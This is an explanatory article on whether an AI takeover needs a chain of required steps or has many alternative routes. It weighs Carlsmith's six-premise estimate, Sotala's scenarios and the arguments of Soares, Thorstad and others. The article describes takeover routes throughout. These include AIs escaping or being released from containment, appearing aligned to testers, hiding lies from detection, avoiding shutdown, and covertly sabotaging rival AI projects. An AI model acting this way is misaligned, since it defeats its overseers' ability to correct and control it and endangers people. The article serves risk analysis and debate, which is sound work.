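# Does an AI takeover need every step to succeed, or would any of many routes do?

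## What it means for a takeover plan to be a chain or a set of alternatives

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people die. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very fast AI progress would bring, gives the usual reason for worry. Many future systems will act towards goals, and a system whose goals conflict with human interests may prefer a world that it fully controls, and so may disempower the people trying to control it. Researchers disagree widely about how likely this is. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, and some is about whether an AI would need a long series of steps to go its way, so that a single failure would stop it, or would have many routes to power and need only one of them to work.

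The usual measure of "enough power" is a *decisive strategic advantage*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a lead in technology or other means large enough for complete world domination. How large that is depends on the surroundings. According to the EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, since the winner may have to be safe from every present and future attack.

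Other writers chose different end points. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, added a lower threshold, the *major strategic advantage*, which is enough to cause a global catastrophe with ten million or more deaths but not necessarily enough for world domination. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, went one event further than Bostrom. Their model assumes that a catastrophe occurs only when an AI with a decisive strategic advantage uses it to cause one. The choice of end point affects every estimate built on it, because a stricter one adds a step to the chain and a looser one allows more routes.

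### All of these, or any of these

A conjunctive event happens only if all of its parts happen (A and B and C). Boarding an international flight is conjunctive because the traveller needs a valid passport, a ticket and a taxi that reaches the airport in time. A disjunctive event happens if at least one of its parts happens (A or B or C). For example, a kitchen floor gets wet if a pipe leaks, the dishwasher overflows or somebody leaves a tap running.

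Safety engineers draw both structures in a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces a failure back to its causes. Bell Laboratories developed the method in 1962 to analyse the launch control system of the Minuteman I missile, according to IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis*. The failure above an AND gate occurs only if all the causes below it occur, while any one cause is enough at an OR gate. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) illustrates the AND gate with an electrical circuit that loses all power when both fuel cells and the battery fail. Its example of an OR gate is a valve that may be closed because of a hardware failure, a human error or a test.

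Accounts of AI catastrophe often combine required steps with alternatives. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, lists the conditions for a fast catastrophe, in which each transition takes minutes to a couple of weeks. All the conditions must hold, but the second can be met in either of two ways. A superintelligent agent must exist. It must already have the knowledge it needs or acquire it quickly. It must quickly turn knowledge into control, the knowledge and control together must make it competent enough to cause a catastrophe, and it must quickly misuse that competence.

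Luuk derives three typical routes from this one formula. In the first, a machine capable of catastrophe already exists, protected only by a thin layer of authorisation. In the second, the AI escalates entirely in the digital world. In the third, it has to invent new physical technology, and Luuk expects the fast version of this route to fail because experiments take time. Luuk's account therefore presents takeover as a chain in the formula and as a set of alternatives in the three routes.

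It also matters whether the listed conditions are sufficient or necessary, because only a list of necessary conditions can show that takeover is improbable. Luuk offers his conditions as jointly sufficient, meaning that the catastrophe follows if they all hold but could also happen in some other way. The probability that they all hold is therefore a lower bound on the probability of the catastrophe. The six conditions in Barrett and Baum's model are necessary for the catastrophe it describes, so its probability cannot exceed that of the least likely condition.

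### Plan, argument and survival

Writers apply the words "conjunctive" and "disjunctive" to three different things, and often do not say which they mean.

An AI's takeover plan consists of *steps*, things it must do in the world, such as getting free of its developers or acquiring money and computers. A *route* is a complete way of reaching control, made of one or more steps. A single route is usually a chain, while the routes taken together are alternatives. Sotala was describing alternatives when he wrote of paths where "A or B or C could happen" and any one of them would be enough for a bad outcome. He did this partly to avoid an objection to telling a single detailed story, in which an AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. The objection is that such a story piles up burdensome details, and Sotala thinks it is correct.

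The labels also apply to the argument that takeover is a serious risk. Its parts are *stages*, claims whose probabilities somebody estimates and multiplies. Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?", for instance, multiplies six. Stages can look very unlike steps, as Barrett and Baum's six conditions show:

- superintelligence through repeated self-improvement is possible;
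- people create an AI able to begin that process;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

Only the failure of containment seems to require action by the AI, and even that can happen without any if the developers never build containment for a superintelligence. The other conditions concern what is possible, what people do and what the AI wants. So a long list of stages doesn't show that the AI has a long list of things to do.

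The labels flip when the outcome is humanity keeping control instead of an AI taking over. People can prevent a takeover that requires A, B and C by stopping any one of them, but if any one would be enough for takeover, they have to stop all three. Barrett and Baum work through this reversal for the measures meant to give an AI safe goals. If an AND gate joins the failures of those measures, safety fails only when all of them fail, so one working measure is enough. If an OR gate joins them, every measure has to work. Barrett and Baum could not tell which gate was right, so they labelled the gates "AND/OR?".

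A correct tree gives the same probabilities whether it is drawn in terms of failure or success. NASA calculates the reliability of a pair of valves both ways and gets a failure probability of about 8 in 10,000 each time. If two people analyze the same situation in these two ways and get very different risks, they have used different numbers or at least one of them has left something out.

Since plan, argument and survival are different things, one person can consistently call an AI's plan disjunctive and the argument for risk conjunctive. Such a person thinks a superintelligent AI that wanted power would find many ways to get it, but doubts that anyone will build a superintelligent AI or that it would want power.

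### The arithmetic

For a chain, the *chain rule* of probability gives the answer:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The word "given" marks a *conditional probability*, which is the probability of a stage assuming all earlier stages have happened. The rule holds for any events, even if they depend on each other. Six stages at 50% each give 1.6%. Six stages at 90% give 53%, so a chain of very likely stages still has a 47% chance of failing. The product is only as accurate as the conditional estimates, and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks errors in these estimates lead to what he calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*, which is reaching a misleadingly low probability by splitting an event into stages and multiplying.

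For alternatives, the easiest way is to start from the case in which nothing works:

P(A or B or C) = 1 − P(A, B and C all fail)

If the routes are independent, meaning that learning whether one succeeded would not change the odds for the others, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their separate chances of failing. For three routes that each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that all three fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 49%.

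Independence is a strong assumption, though, and an estimate for each route does not supply it. Without knowledge of how the routes depend on each other, all that follows is a range:

largest of P(A), P(B), P(C) ≤ P(A or B or C) ≤ P(A) + P(B) + P(C), capped at 1

For the three routes at 20%, the chance that at least one works is between 20% and 60%. It is 20% if all three work in exactly the same circumstances, perhaps because each exploits the same security flaw, since the second and third routes then add nothing to the first. It rises to 60% if no two routes would ever work in the same circumstances, because their probabilities then add up.

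The probability of a chain has the same kind of limits when we only have stand-alone probabilities for its parts, estimated without assuming that the earlier parts have come true. A chain can be no more probable than its least probable part, and no less probable than one minus the sum of the parts' chances of failing, or zero if that is negative. For example, if each of six parts has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all six succeed is at least 40%.

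| Structure | Stand-alone probability of each part | If the parts are independent | If their dependence is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six parts, all must succeed | 50% | 1.6% | 0% to 50% |
| Six parts, all must succeed | 90% | 53% | 40% to 90% |
| Three routes, any one is enough | 20% | 49% | 20% to 60% |

The ranges are wide enough to cover most of the disagreement about takeover. Giving six steps a 50% chance each does not by itself imply a risk of 1.6%, nor does giving three routes a 20% chance each imply a risk near 50%, because both figures also assume independence.

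### The LessWrong debate of 2011

The dispute predates today's AI systems. In 2011, users of LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, argued over whether an *intelligence explosion* is conjunctive (it requires several things to all happen) or disjunctive (any of several paths would lead to it). An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which an AI makes itself smarter and so gets better at making itself smarter. The user lukeprog had written in a draft that such an explosion might be fairly probable because, like the evolution of eyes or the emergence of markets, it could happen in many ways. The draft cited psychological research in which people underestimated the probability of disjunctive events. The same research found that people overestimate the probability of conjunctive events, so it gives some support to both sides.

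In *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, the user XiXiDu gave the example of Mary, who will buy something at a supermarket if she is hungry, thirsty or needs a new coffee machine. Any one of these reasons is enough. But she will buy something only if she has money, has some need and finds the shop open. Both descriptions fit the same shopping trip, so listing alternative reasons does not make a purchase likely. XiXiDu agreed that an advanced AI could be dangerous in many ways, but only under several assumptions that XiXiDu disputed, including explosive self-improvement.

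A takeover plan can be disjunctive, meaning that any one of several routes would be enough, even when the argument for takeover risk is conjunctive because every route depends on the same presuppositions. Suppose that the presuppositions have a 10% chance of being true, that takeover cannot happen without them, and that if they are true, there is a 90% chance that at least one route works. The risk of takeover is then 9%, and adding more routes cannot raise it above 10%.

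One commenter replied that the question was a "false dichotomy", because any logical formula can be rewritten either as a set of alternative chains or as a chain in which each link is a set of alternatives. That is logically correct, but rewriting the formula does not settle how probable it is. Another commenter objected that XiXiDu had only raised the possibility of hidden requirements, without showing that any of them was doubtful. This commenter listed four candidates and put the first three at 98% or more. Three steps at 98% have a combined probability of about 94%, so a chain gives the sceptic little support until somebody finds a doubtful step.

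Some of the participants were also talking about different things. XiXiDu quoted a June 2011 interview with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky admitted that anyone can rephrase a prediction so that it seems to depend on endless conditions, but he still saw many questionable conditions behind the claim that the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with AI risk, was doing useful work. Another LessWrong post, *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, called the case for AI risk "strongly conjunctive" in a discussion of whether the institute deserved donations. lukeprog and Karnofsky could both have been right, because an intelligence explosion can have many possible causes even if one charity's plan for dealing with it depends on a dozen doubtful assumptions.

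The two sides disagree on three questions. The first is whether steps succeed or fail together, so that an AI able to manage one would probably manage the next. The second is whether the alternative routes share requirements, in which case a single obstacle could block them all. The third is which outcome needs everything to go right, takeover or human survival.

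## The view that takeover needs many things to go right

People who think takeover is unlikely often argue that an AI would have to get many things right, after its developers had got several things wrong, and that one failure would stop the whole plan. They often have no single decisive objection, and they don't need to know which step would fail. Someone who gives each of six requirements a 70% chance of being met, assuming the earlier ones have been, would put the chance of meeting all six at about 12%.

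### Vivid stories and missing evidence

The combined probability of many steps is easy to overestimate when they are told as a story. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Burdensome Details*, explained that an extra detail can make a prediction sound more plausible even though it can only make the prediction less probable. One of the examples is a forecast that Ronald Reagan would support unwed mothers. It sounds more believable with the added claim that he would cut support to local governments, because the cut fits people's picture of Reagan. Yudkowsky himself expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, so sceptics of takeover are not the only people who make this point about detail.

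Suppose that in a takeover story an AI steals cryptocurrency, rents servers with it, copies itself onto them and pays a laboratory to make a pathogen. Not all of these details are requirements. According to the Alignment Forum's entry on *burdensome details*, we can add up the probabilities of the different ways to fill in any details that a theory leaves open. The AI could have hacked into the servers instead of renting them, so the general claim that an AI could gain access to computers is not weakened if this particular theft is improbable. The sceptic is more interested in the story's unstated assumptions that nobody traces the money, the servers keep running, the laboratory asks no questions and no other AI interferes.

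Detail does not always make a story more believable, though. In six studies, Redden and Frederick (2011, *Unpacking Unpacking*) found that listing an event's subcases often made it seem less likely, especially when the details already came easily to mind. The extra detail made the event seem less simple, which people took as a sign that it was less likely. A vivid takeover story may therefore make takeover seem less likely to some listeners. However people react, a conjunction cannot be more probable than any of its parts.

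Evidence for one step may also fail to support the next. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) analyse how an AI-related failure could grow into a permanent disaster, and which barriers could stop it, in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* In one of their sequences, a hazard has effects in the real world, the effects spread, nobody manages to intervene, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows and attempts at recovery fail. They want a separate empirical or theoretical argument for each transition. For example, research on linked networks shows how a local failure can spread, but gives no reason to think that humanity could never recover. Similarly, people may hand many decisions to AI systems without losing control for good, as long as they can still challenge those decisions and replace the systems.

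### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set out all the steps leading to an AI takeover and assigned a probability to each. He wanted to state the core argument for concern fully enough that people could disagree with particular parts of it, and was not trying to debunk the risk.

The premises are about what Carlsmith calls *APS systems*. These systems have advanced capability, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They plan agentically, using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also have strategic awareness, meaning that those models represent reasonably accurately what gaining and keeping power over humans would achieve.

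Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, and every premise is about what happens by 2070. The last column shows the running product of the probabilities.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
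| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5%. Takeover happens at premise 5, and premise 6 is a judgement about how bad that would be. He gives premise 6 a probability of 95%, though he had not thought about that number very much. The remaining 5% leaves room for AI systems that would create a good future without us.

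The 65% for premise 1 was Carlsmith's own forecast in 2021, which drew on research at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. He invited readers to use their own number. A reader who is certain that people will build such systems by 2070 gets about 8% from his numbers for the other five premises.

He gave premise 2 a probability of 80% because planning and strategic awareness should help with many of the things people want AI to do. The remaining 20% mainly reflects the possibility that many tasks don't need this combination. For example, collections of specialised systems might do the work without forming an agent.

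Under premise 3, a system is safe enough if it behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets. Carlsmith thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might do much to achieve this. He expected it to be very hard to make a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, since machine learning selects for measurable behaviour and gives developers no direct control over a system's objectives, but premise 3 doesn't require that for safety. A misaligned system also has to look good enough to deploy. Pretending to be aligned would work only if the system cared about being deployed and nobody caught it, and developers would have legal and commercial reasons to hold back a system they doubted. However, useful systems are tempting to deploy, and some developers will be overconfident or in a hurry.

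The threshold in premise 4 is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith expected *warning shots* before damage reached that level: smaller episodes of misaligned power-seeking in weaker systems, which people would notice and correct. Companies and governments would also have strong reasons to avoid mistakes this large. He still gave the premise a 65% probability because, if the earlier premises are true, developers with very different levels of caution can build systems that are both tempting and dangerous, and he was pessimistic about international coordination.

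Premises 1 to 3 concern what people can build, what they will want to build and what they will find hard to make safe. Premise 4 is partly about motives and partly about success, because an AI has to succeed at something to do a trillion dollars of damage. Only premise 5 is purely about whether AI systems that seek power can get enough of it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) similarly sorts claims close to Carlsmith's into preconditions, misalignment, power-seeking and existential consequences.

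This division limits how far an argument about the AI's many options can raise Carlsmith's estimate. If premise 5 were certain, the total would rise from 5% to 13%. If premise 4 were also certain, it would be 20%. Raising it further would require arguments about what people will build and how hard it is to align, which a list of routes to power doesn't address.

### From a trillion dollars of damage to control of the world

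Carlsmith gives premise 5 a 40% probability, starting from the point that an AI can seek power and fail to get it. Whether it succeeds depends on its abilities and on the opposition it meets. By then, people will probably have better ways of detecting and constraining bad behaviour, some of them using other AI systems. A misaligned system may also have misaligned rivals, although they might cooperate with it. A system that outperforms the best individual humans does not necessarily outperform the best human organisations equipped with the best technology.

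He went through the things that such a system might need and might struggle to get:

- To become more capable, it may need computing power, data and slow trial and error in the real world.
- Secrecy is hard to combine with manufacturing or scientific work, which need visible infrastructure, and a chip factory costs billions of dollars.
- Skill at hacking counts only relative to the defences of the time.
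- Where factories, laboratories and weapons still depend on human labour, the AI has to pay, persuade, deceive or threaten people.

Carlsmith offers these as illustrations, not as a series of required steps, and some can substitute for others. An AI could buy or rent computing power instead of stealing it, and it could gain much of its influence peacefully by selling useful goods and services.

Failures would also change how people behave. After a serious incident, companies might recall products, and governments might pass laws or even agree on a global ban that had seemed impossible. Carlsmith cites two precedents: some countries' retreat from nuclear power after high-profile accidents, and the world's restraint about human cloning.

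Carlsmith also gave reasons to doubt this optimism. Developers can notice a problem without solving it. If they penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies that they would detect. More capable systems are better at judging which attempts would fail, so the warning shots may stop while the problem remains. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and formed a consensus about climate change in the 1980s, but Carlsmith pointed out in 2021 that the problem was still growing. If AI capabilities rise very quickly, people will have far less time to respond.

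Two further points keep the 40% estimate from being much lower. First, many AI systems could disempower humanity between them, so premise 5 does not require one AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are powerless even though no single human rules the world. Second, the 40% applies only to worlds in which misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. Earlier safeguards have failed in those worlds, and Carlsmith thought that things would then be "looking dire".

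None of this gives a reason to choose 40% over 25% or 60%. Carlsmith called his numbers subjective and unstable. His low-end and high-end estimates for the premises gave an overall estimate ranging from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he gave no revised numbers for the individual premises.

### Routes that miss the chain

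Carlsmith's product is a lower bound even for the kind of catastrophe he was considering. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives of premise 2, or a system that doesn't meet the APS definition might seek power anyway. He would add only a percentage point or two for such cases, because he thought the premises captured most of his uncertainty and he would be much less worried if one of them turned out to be false.

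On the other hand, the whole picture struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are generally wrong, often in ways nobody discussing them had considered. This is close to the worry about burdensome detail. He tried to allow for it in his numbers but admitted this was difficult.

Sienicki and Sienicki insist on arguing for each transition, but they deny that one sequence fits every route. They describe a series of barriers that might fail: alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention and recovery. But a developer can deploy a system even when its evaluation worked perfectly, and a catastrophe caused by human misuse can begin with an AI that does exactly what its user asks, without any failure of alignment. They also object to multiplying factors such as capability, autonomy and access into one risk score, because a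 zero for any factor would make the whole score zero, even though an AI with no direct access to tools can still do harm through people who act on its output.

Their accounting of the total keeps a place for what a chain leaves out:

P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss given catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without catastrophe)

Permanent loss here means extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which humanity can never recover, or a permanent loss of human influence. Influence can be lost gradually, as people hand over more and more decisions until they have no realistic way of taking them back. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and would lead to permanent loss in 20% of cases. This route contributes 2% to the total risk. If gradual loss without a catastrophe has a 3% chance, the total is 5%, and anyone who examined only the catastrophe route would miss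 most of the risk. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate any of these probabilities, so their analysis shows what an estimate has to include but not how large it should be.

### Doubts about alignment

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog put the main doubts somewhere else. He was reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone. His review has five stages, each conditional on the ones before:

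- people build superintelligent agents (90%);
- today's training methods leave them catastrophically misaligned (30%);
- better alignment methods do not fix this (30%);
- humanity does not shut AI down after near misses (40%);
- the AI is able to kill or otherwise disempower everyone (80%).

The product is 2.6%. Most of the reduction comes from the two alignment stages, since only 9% of the cases that reach them get past both. Bentham's Bulldog expects that rewarding AI systems for good behaviour in many different settings will probably make them friendly. If it doesn't, researchers can still inspect a system's reasoning, set traps for it and use AI to help with alignment research. He thinks an AI that reached the final stage would probably win, but he gives it a 20% chance of failing because it might need experiments that it could not hide, or because there may be no cheap technology capable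 of killing everyone.

His 80% is much higher than Carlsmith's 40%, but Bentham's Bulldog counts the chance of a shutdown separately. He expects AI to make serious attempts before it is strong enough to succeed, and he thinks people would react much as they did to Chernobyl. The two are fairly close on what happens once somebody has built a misaligned AI, since his last two stages together come to 32% and Carlsmith's premises 4 and 5 come to 26%.

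Bentham's Bulldog also used the chain of stages to argue against near-certainty of doom. Even with a 90% chance of things going wrong at each of the five stages, the overall chance of doom is only 59%. Yudkowsky considers this kind of multiplication misleading, but a person who is almost certain of doom has to be very confident about every stage or deny that these are the right stages. A December 2025 review of the book in Lawfare found open questions at much the same stages: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

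### Breaking the chain at one link

A critic can focus on some of the premises without doubting them all. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lists possible objections to several of Carlsmith's premises, such as doubts that the technology is feasible or that disempowerment would be catastrophic, but sets them aside. He argues instead against an idea that supports both the difficulty of alignment (premise 3) and the prediction that misaligned systems will seek power (premise 4).

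*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that agents with very different goals will all find certain things useful, including power. Thorstad separates three claims that people tend to conflate. The weakest is that power would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of intelligent agents would therefore pursue it. He thinks the argument for takeover needs a still stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of agents would probably pursue such things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

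Misalignment alone does not show that an AI would disempower humanity. An AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but harmless. The takeover argument needs an AI that hardly minds disempowering humanity, or one that wants something else enough to do it anyway. Thorstad grants that training often produces the wrong goals. For example, one agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. But he regards such cases as small errors in simple systems. When he told the language model GPT-4o to cure cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds.

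The refusal is weak evidence about a future system's goals. As Carlsmith pointed out, a strategically aware system would know what behaviour its testers wanted and would have reason to produce it whatever its goals were.

Thorstad also examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which seems to show that AI would seek power. In their model, an agent moves between states and collects rewards. They prove that, for most ways of assigning rewards to states, the agent does best to keep more options open. Shutdown leaves it with no options, so it will usually avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that an agent can resist shutdown without wanting to disempower anyone. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. The same theorem implies that most agents would go there. If a sensible agent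 would see that those states are all much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour. The theorem also doesn't show which rewards training would produce.

Two of Carlsmith's premises depend on the same idea, so doubt about it lowers both probabilities. Halving both would cut his total from about 5% to 1.3%. Thorstad does not show that they should fall that far. He argues that the leading arguments fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but this does not show that it is false, and Carlsmith's 40% and 65% already reflect considerable doubt. It is also debatable whether Carlsmith's argument needs a claim about a wide range of agents, since Premise 4 requires only that *some* deployed systems seek power.

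### How much risk is acceptable

Even a low probability from multiplying the steps can be very alarming. Carlsmith called the risk "disturbingly substantive" when his estimate was still 5%. Bentham's Bulldog considers 2.6% an insane level of danger, higher than a person's risk of dying in a car accident, and wants the world to do far more about it. Max Harms, who works on alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares is president, disputed the review but wrote that it got the most important part right.

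Bentham's Bulldog disagrees with the book partly about strategy. Little besides a worldwide ban on the technology seems worth trying if doom is nearly certain without one. But if several barriers each have a fair chance of preventing doom, work on any of them reduces the risk, and he gives alignment research high priority. Thorstad, who is less alarmed, thinks the attention governments now give to existential risk from AI calls for a stronger argument than the ones he examined, and that doubts about the risk may make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes.

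## The view that many separate routes would each be enough

A critic can be right that every takeover story is improbable and still badly underestimate the risk. Suppose an AI has to meet three requirements and has three ways to meet each one, and that each way independently has a 40% chance of working. There are 27 possible stories in which the AI uses one way for each requirement, and each story has only a 6.4% chance of working. But the chance that at least one way works is 78% for each requirement, so the AI has about a 48% chance of meeting all three.

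This calculation assumes the AI can use whichever routes turn out to work, so the ability to plan matters a great deal. A burglar who can try every door is more likely to get in than one who must choose a door in advance, but the advantage is smaller if rattling a handle wakes the household. Similarly, an AI benefits from having many routes only if it can find out which are open without alerting people, or can survive a failed attempt and try again.

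In the blog post *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008), Yudkowsky gave three short arguments that AI could improve itself very suddenly, and he thought this could happen even if only one of them was true. He first quoted a remark that lawyers like to give the jury one motive for a murder, even though several possible motives would make a stronger case. One of his arguments was that humans have only four times the brain volume of chimpanzees, whereas an AI might suddenly get a thousand times as much computing power. A commenter answered that bottlenose dolphins have twice the brain volume of other dolphins without being massively more powerful. Another complained that Yudkowsky kept arguing that sudden improvement was possible and writing as if this made it inevitable.

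### Sotala's alternatives

Kaj Sotala worked the view out in most detail, first in blog posts and then in a book chapter. In the first post, Sotala, in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), described four ways an AI could gain a decisive advantage:

- In a *hardware overhang*, computers get ahead of software, so the first good algorithm for general intelligence can immediately run as thousands or millions of AIs.
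- In a *speed explosion*, AIs design faster hardware, run on it, and design the next generation sooner.
- In an intelligence explosion, AIs design smarter AIs.
- Power can also shift gradually, as people hand over one task after another because machines do it more cheaply, until AIs run large parts of society.

These can combine. For example, a hardware overhang could set off a speed explosion.

People who doubt that developers can keep a dangerous AI "boxed" usually argue that a clever enough AI would talk or hack its way out. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, described another route, in which people release the AI themselves. He thought that careful design might prevent an escape, but that this would help only if everyone who builds such an AI wants to confine it. Some companies will release theirs because a competitor has done so. Sotala took the continued use of automated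 trading, even after a software glitch lost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 2012, as a sign that firms accept large risks for large profits. Other developers might think that confinement is unethical or that their AI is harmless. Somebody who is dying or losing a war might release an AI they know to be dangerous, since a small chance of rescue is better than none.

An AI can also gain control while still confined. If its advice is nearly always good, people stop checking it, and an official who follows it can avoid blame when things go wrong. Developers now routinely give AI systems internet access and tools, so it is much easier to imagine them releasing an AI voluntarily than it was in 2016.

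The chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* collects these alternatives and several others. Sotala's 2018 summary, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, lists them roughly as follows.

| What varies | Alternatives |
|---|---|
| Degree of advantage | Decisive; major |
| How capable the AI is when it stops cooperating | Anywhere from very low to very high |
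| Source of capability | Rapid growth of one AI; collective growth; crucial capabilities; gradual shift of power |
| Way of gaining autonomy | Escape; voluntary release; confined but effectively in control |
| Number of AIs | One; several |

*Crucial capabilities* are the abilities an AI would need to take over the world. Bostrom and others had argued that an AI could become superintelligent and that a superintelligence could take over. Sotala pointed out that an AI with the crucial capabilities would be just as dangerous even if it was poor at everything else. The danger therefore remains even if intelligence has many dimensions and no system excels at all of them. His examples of crucial capabilities are social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and he expected there to be others. How strong a capability must be to be dangerous depends on the defences against it. Sometimes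 human-level intelligence is enough, since anyone with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war. However, he chose his examples for the damage they can do, and an AI that can do enormous damage can't necessarily take control.

The table's second level, a major strategic advantage, matters because an AI might act before it is strong enough to dominate the world. Waiting looks sensible if the AI has no competition, but if a rival AI is also preparing, each has a reason to move first, even with a poor chance of success, because its chance may be worse later. Some AIs may only want more freedom to act, or protection from stronger AIs. A failed attempt could still kill millions of people and leave institutions less able to deal with the next attempt.

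Sotala built four example scenarios by choosing an entry from each row. In "The wars of the desperate AIs", many developers build misaligned systems that are not yet very capable. Each system expects a stronger rival to appear, so it attacks while it still has some chance, and several do catastrophic damage before people contain them. In "Is humanity feeling lucky?", a single AI stays confined but advises Google on strategy, and the company becomes too powerful for society to stop. Hard-to-understand code written by the AI then quietly sabotages other AI projects until Google dominates the world.

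In Sotala's table, as in the example with 27 stories, each row offers alternatives, but a scenario needs something from every row. The table assumes that the AI will stop cooperating at some point, and Bentham's Bulldog's doubts are mostly about whether it will. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* objected that Sotala had left out many things that would have to happen. Some of the scenarios are also not takeovers. The desperate AIs lose, so their wars add to the risk of catastrophe but not to the risk that AI systems end up in control.

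### Thinking as the bottleneck

Soares expects many routes for a simpler reason. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), he claimed that the bottleneck on a decisive strategic advantage is very likely cognition "of a deep and high-quality variety", and that an AI with such cognition could get the rest fairly easily. With an internet connection, it could obtain money and hire people to do physical work. He also argued that understanding nature has given people powerful technologies, such as electric light and nuclear fission, and his main example of what an AI might discover is nanotechnology. He added that an AI indifferent to humanity could choose among many crude and destructive actions, while people trying to make the world safe need something much more delicate.

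Soares also expects the necessary ability to arrive suddenly. He thinks he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours of work by six-year-olds. Carlsmith, whose replies appear alongside the comments, found this example fairly convincing but doubted that ability generally arrives this way. The first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet in 1903, and it took time before one could cross the Atlantic. An AI close to inventing a decisive technology might also do impressive things along the way, which would give people some warning. Soares agreed that a nearly finished design would be useful for many purposes, but not that it would do nine-tenths of the job of saving the world.

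Carlsmith's main reply was that when he tried to imagine how an AI could gain a decisive advantage, nanotechnology and biotechnology seemed uniquely frightening, especially if the AI could also hack almost anything. Without them, he wrote, "the stories get harder to tell", referring to stories in which an AI wins through persuasion, economic success or control of conventional weapons. Soares answered that unlimited hacking, nanotechnology, biotechnology, direct manipulation of human minds and unknown physics were easily enough for his argument.

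Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon an AI could get these few abilities, and how well people and other AIs could defend against them by then. If most of the routes need one of the same few breakthroughs, the long list supports the argument less than its length suggests. Other lists have the same problem. However, Carlsmith granted that the largest source of danger may be things nobody has thought of yet, which helps Soares's case but is very hard to quantify.

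Carlsmith also pointed out that almost any story of AI catastrophe involves a trillion dollars of damage and the disempowerment of humanity, so his premises 4 and 5 already cover the different ways of doing the damage. A new route can raise the probabilities of those two premises, but it does not add a separate amount to the total probability.

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied the argument from alternatives to an earlier stage in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He listed advantages that would each be enough for an AI with human-level scientific ability to outperform humans quickly: speed, mathematical ability, the option of running on more hardware, and skill at improving that hardware. To stay level with human scientists for long, an AI would have to lack them all. He thought this unlikely because evolution never selected human brains for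 science, and people struggle even to multiply two fairly small numbers in their heads. Go programs went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest within about a year.

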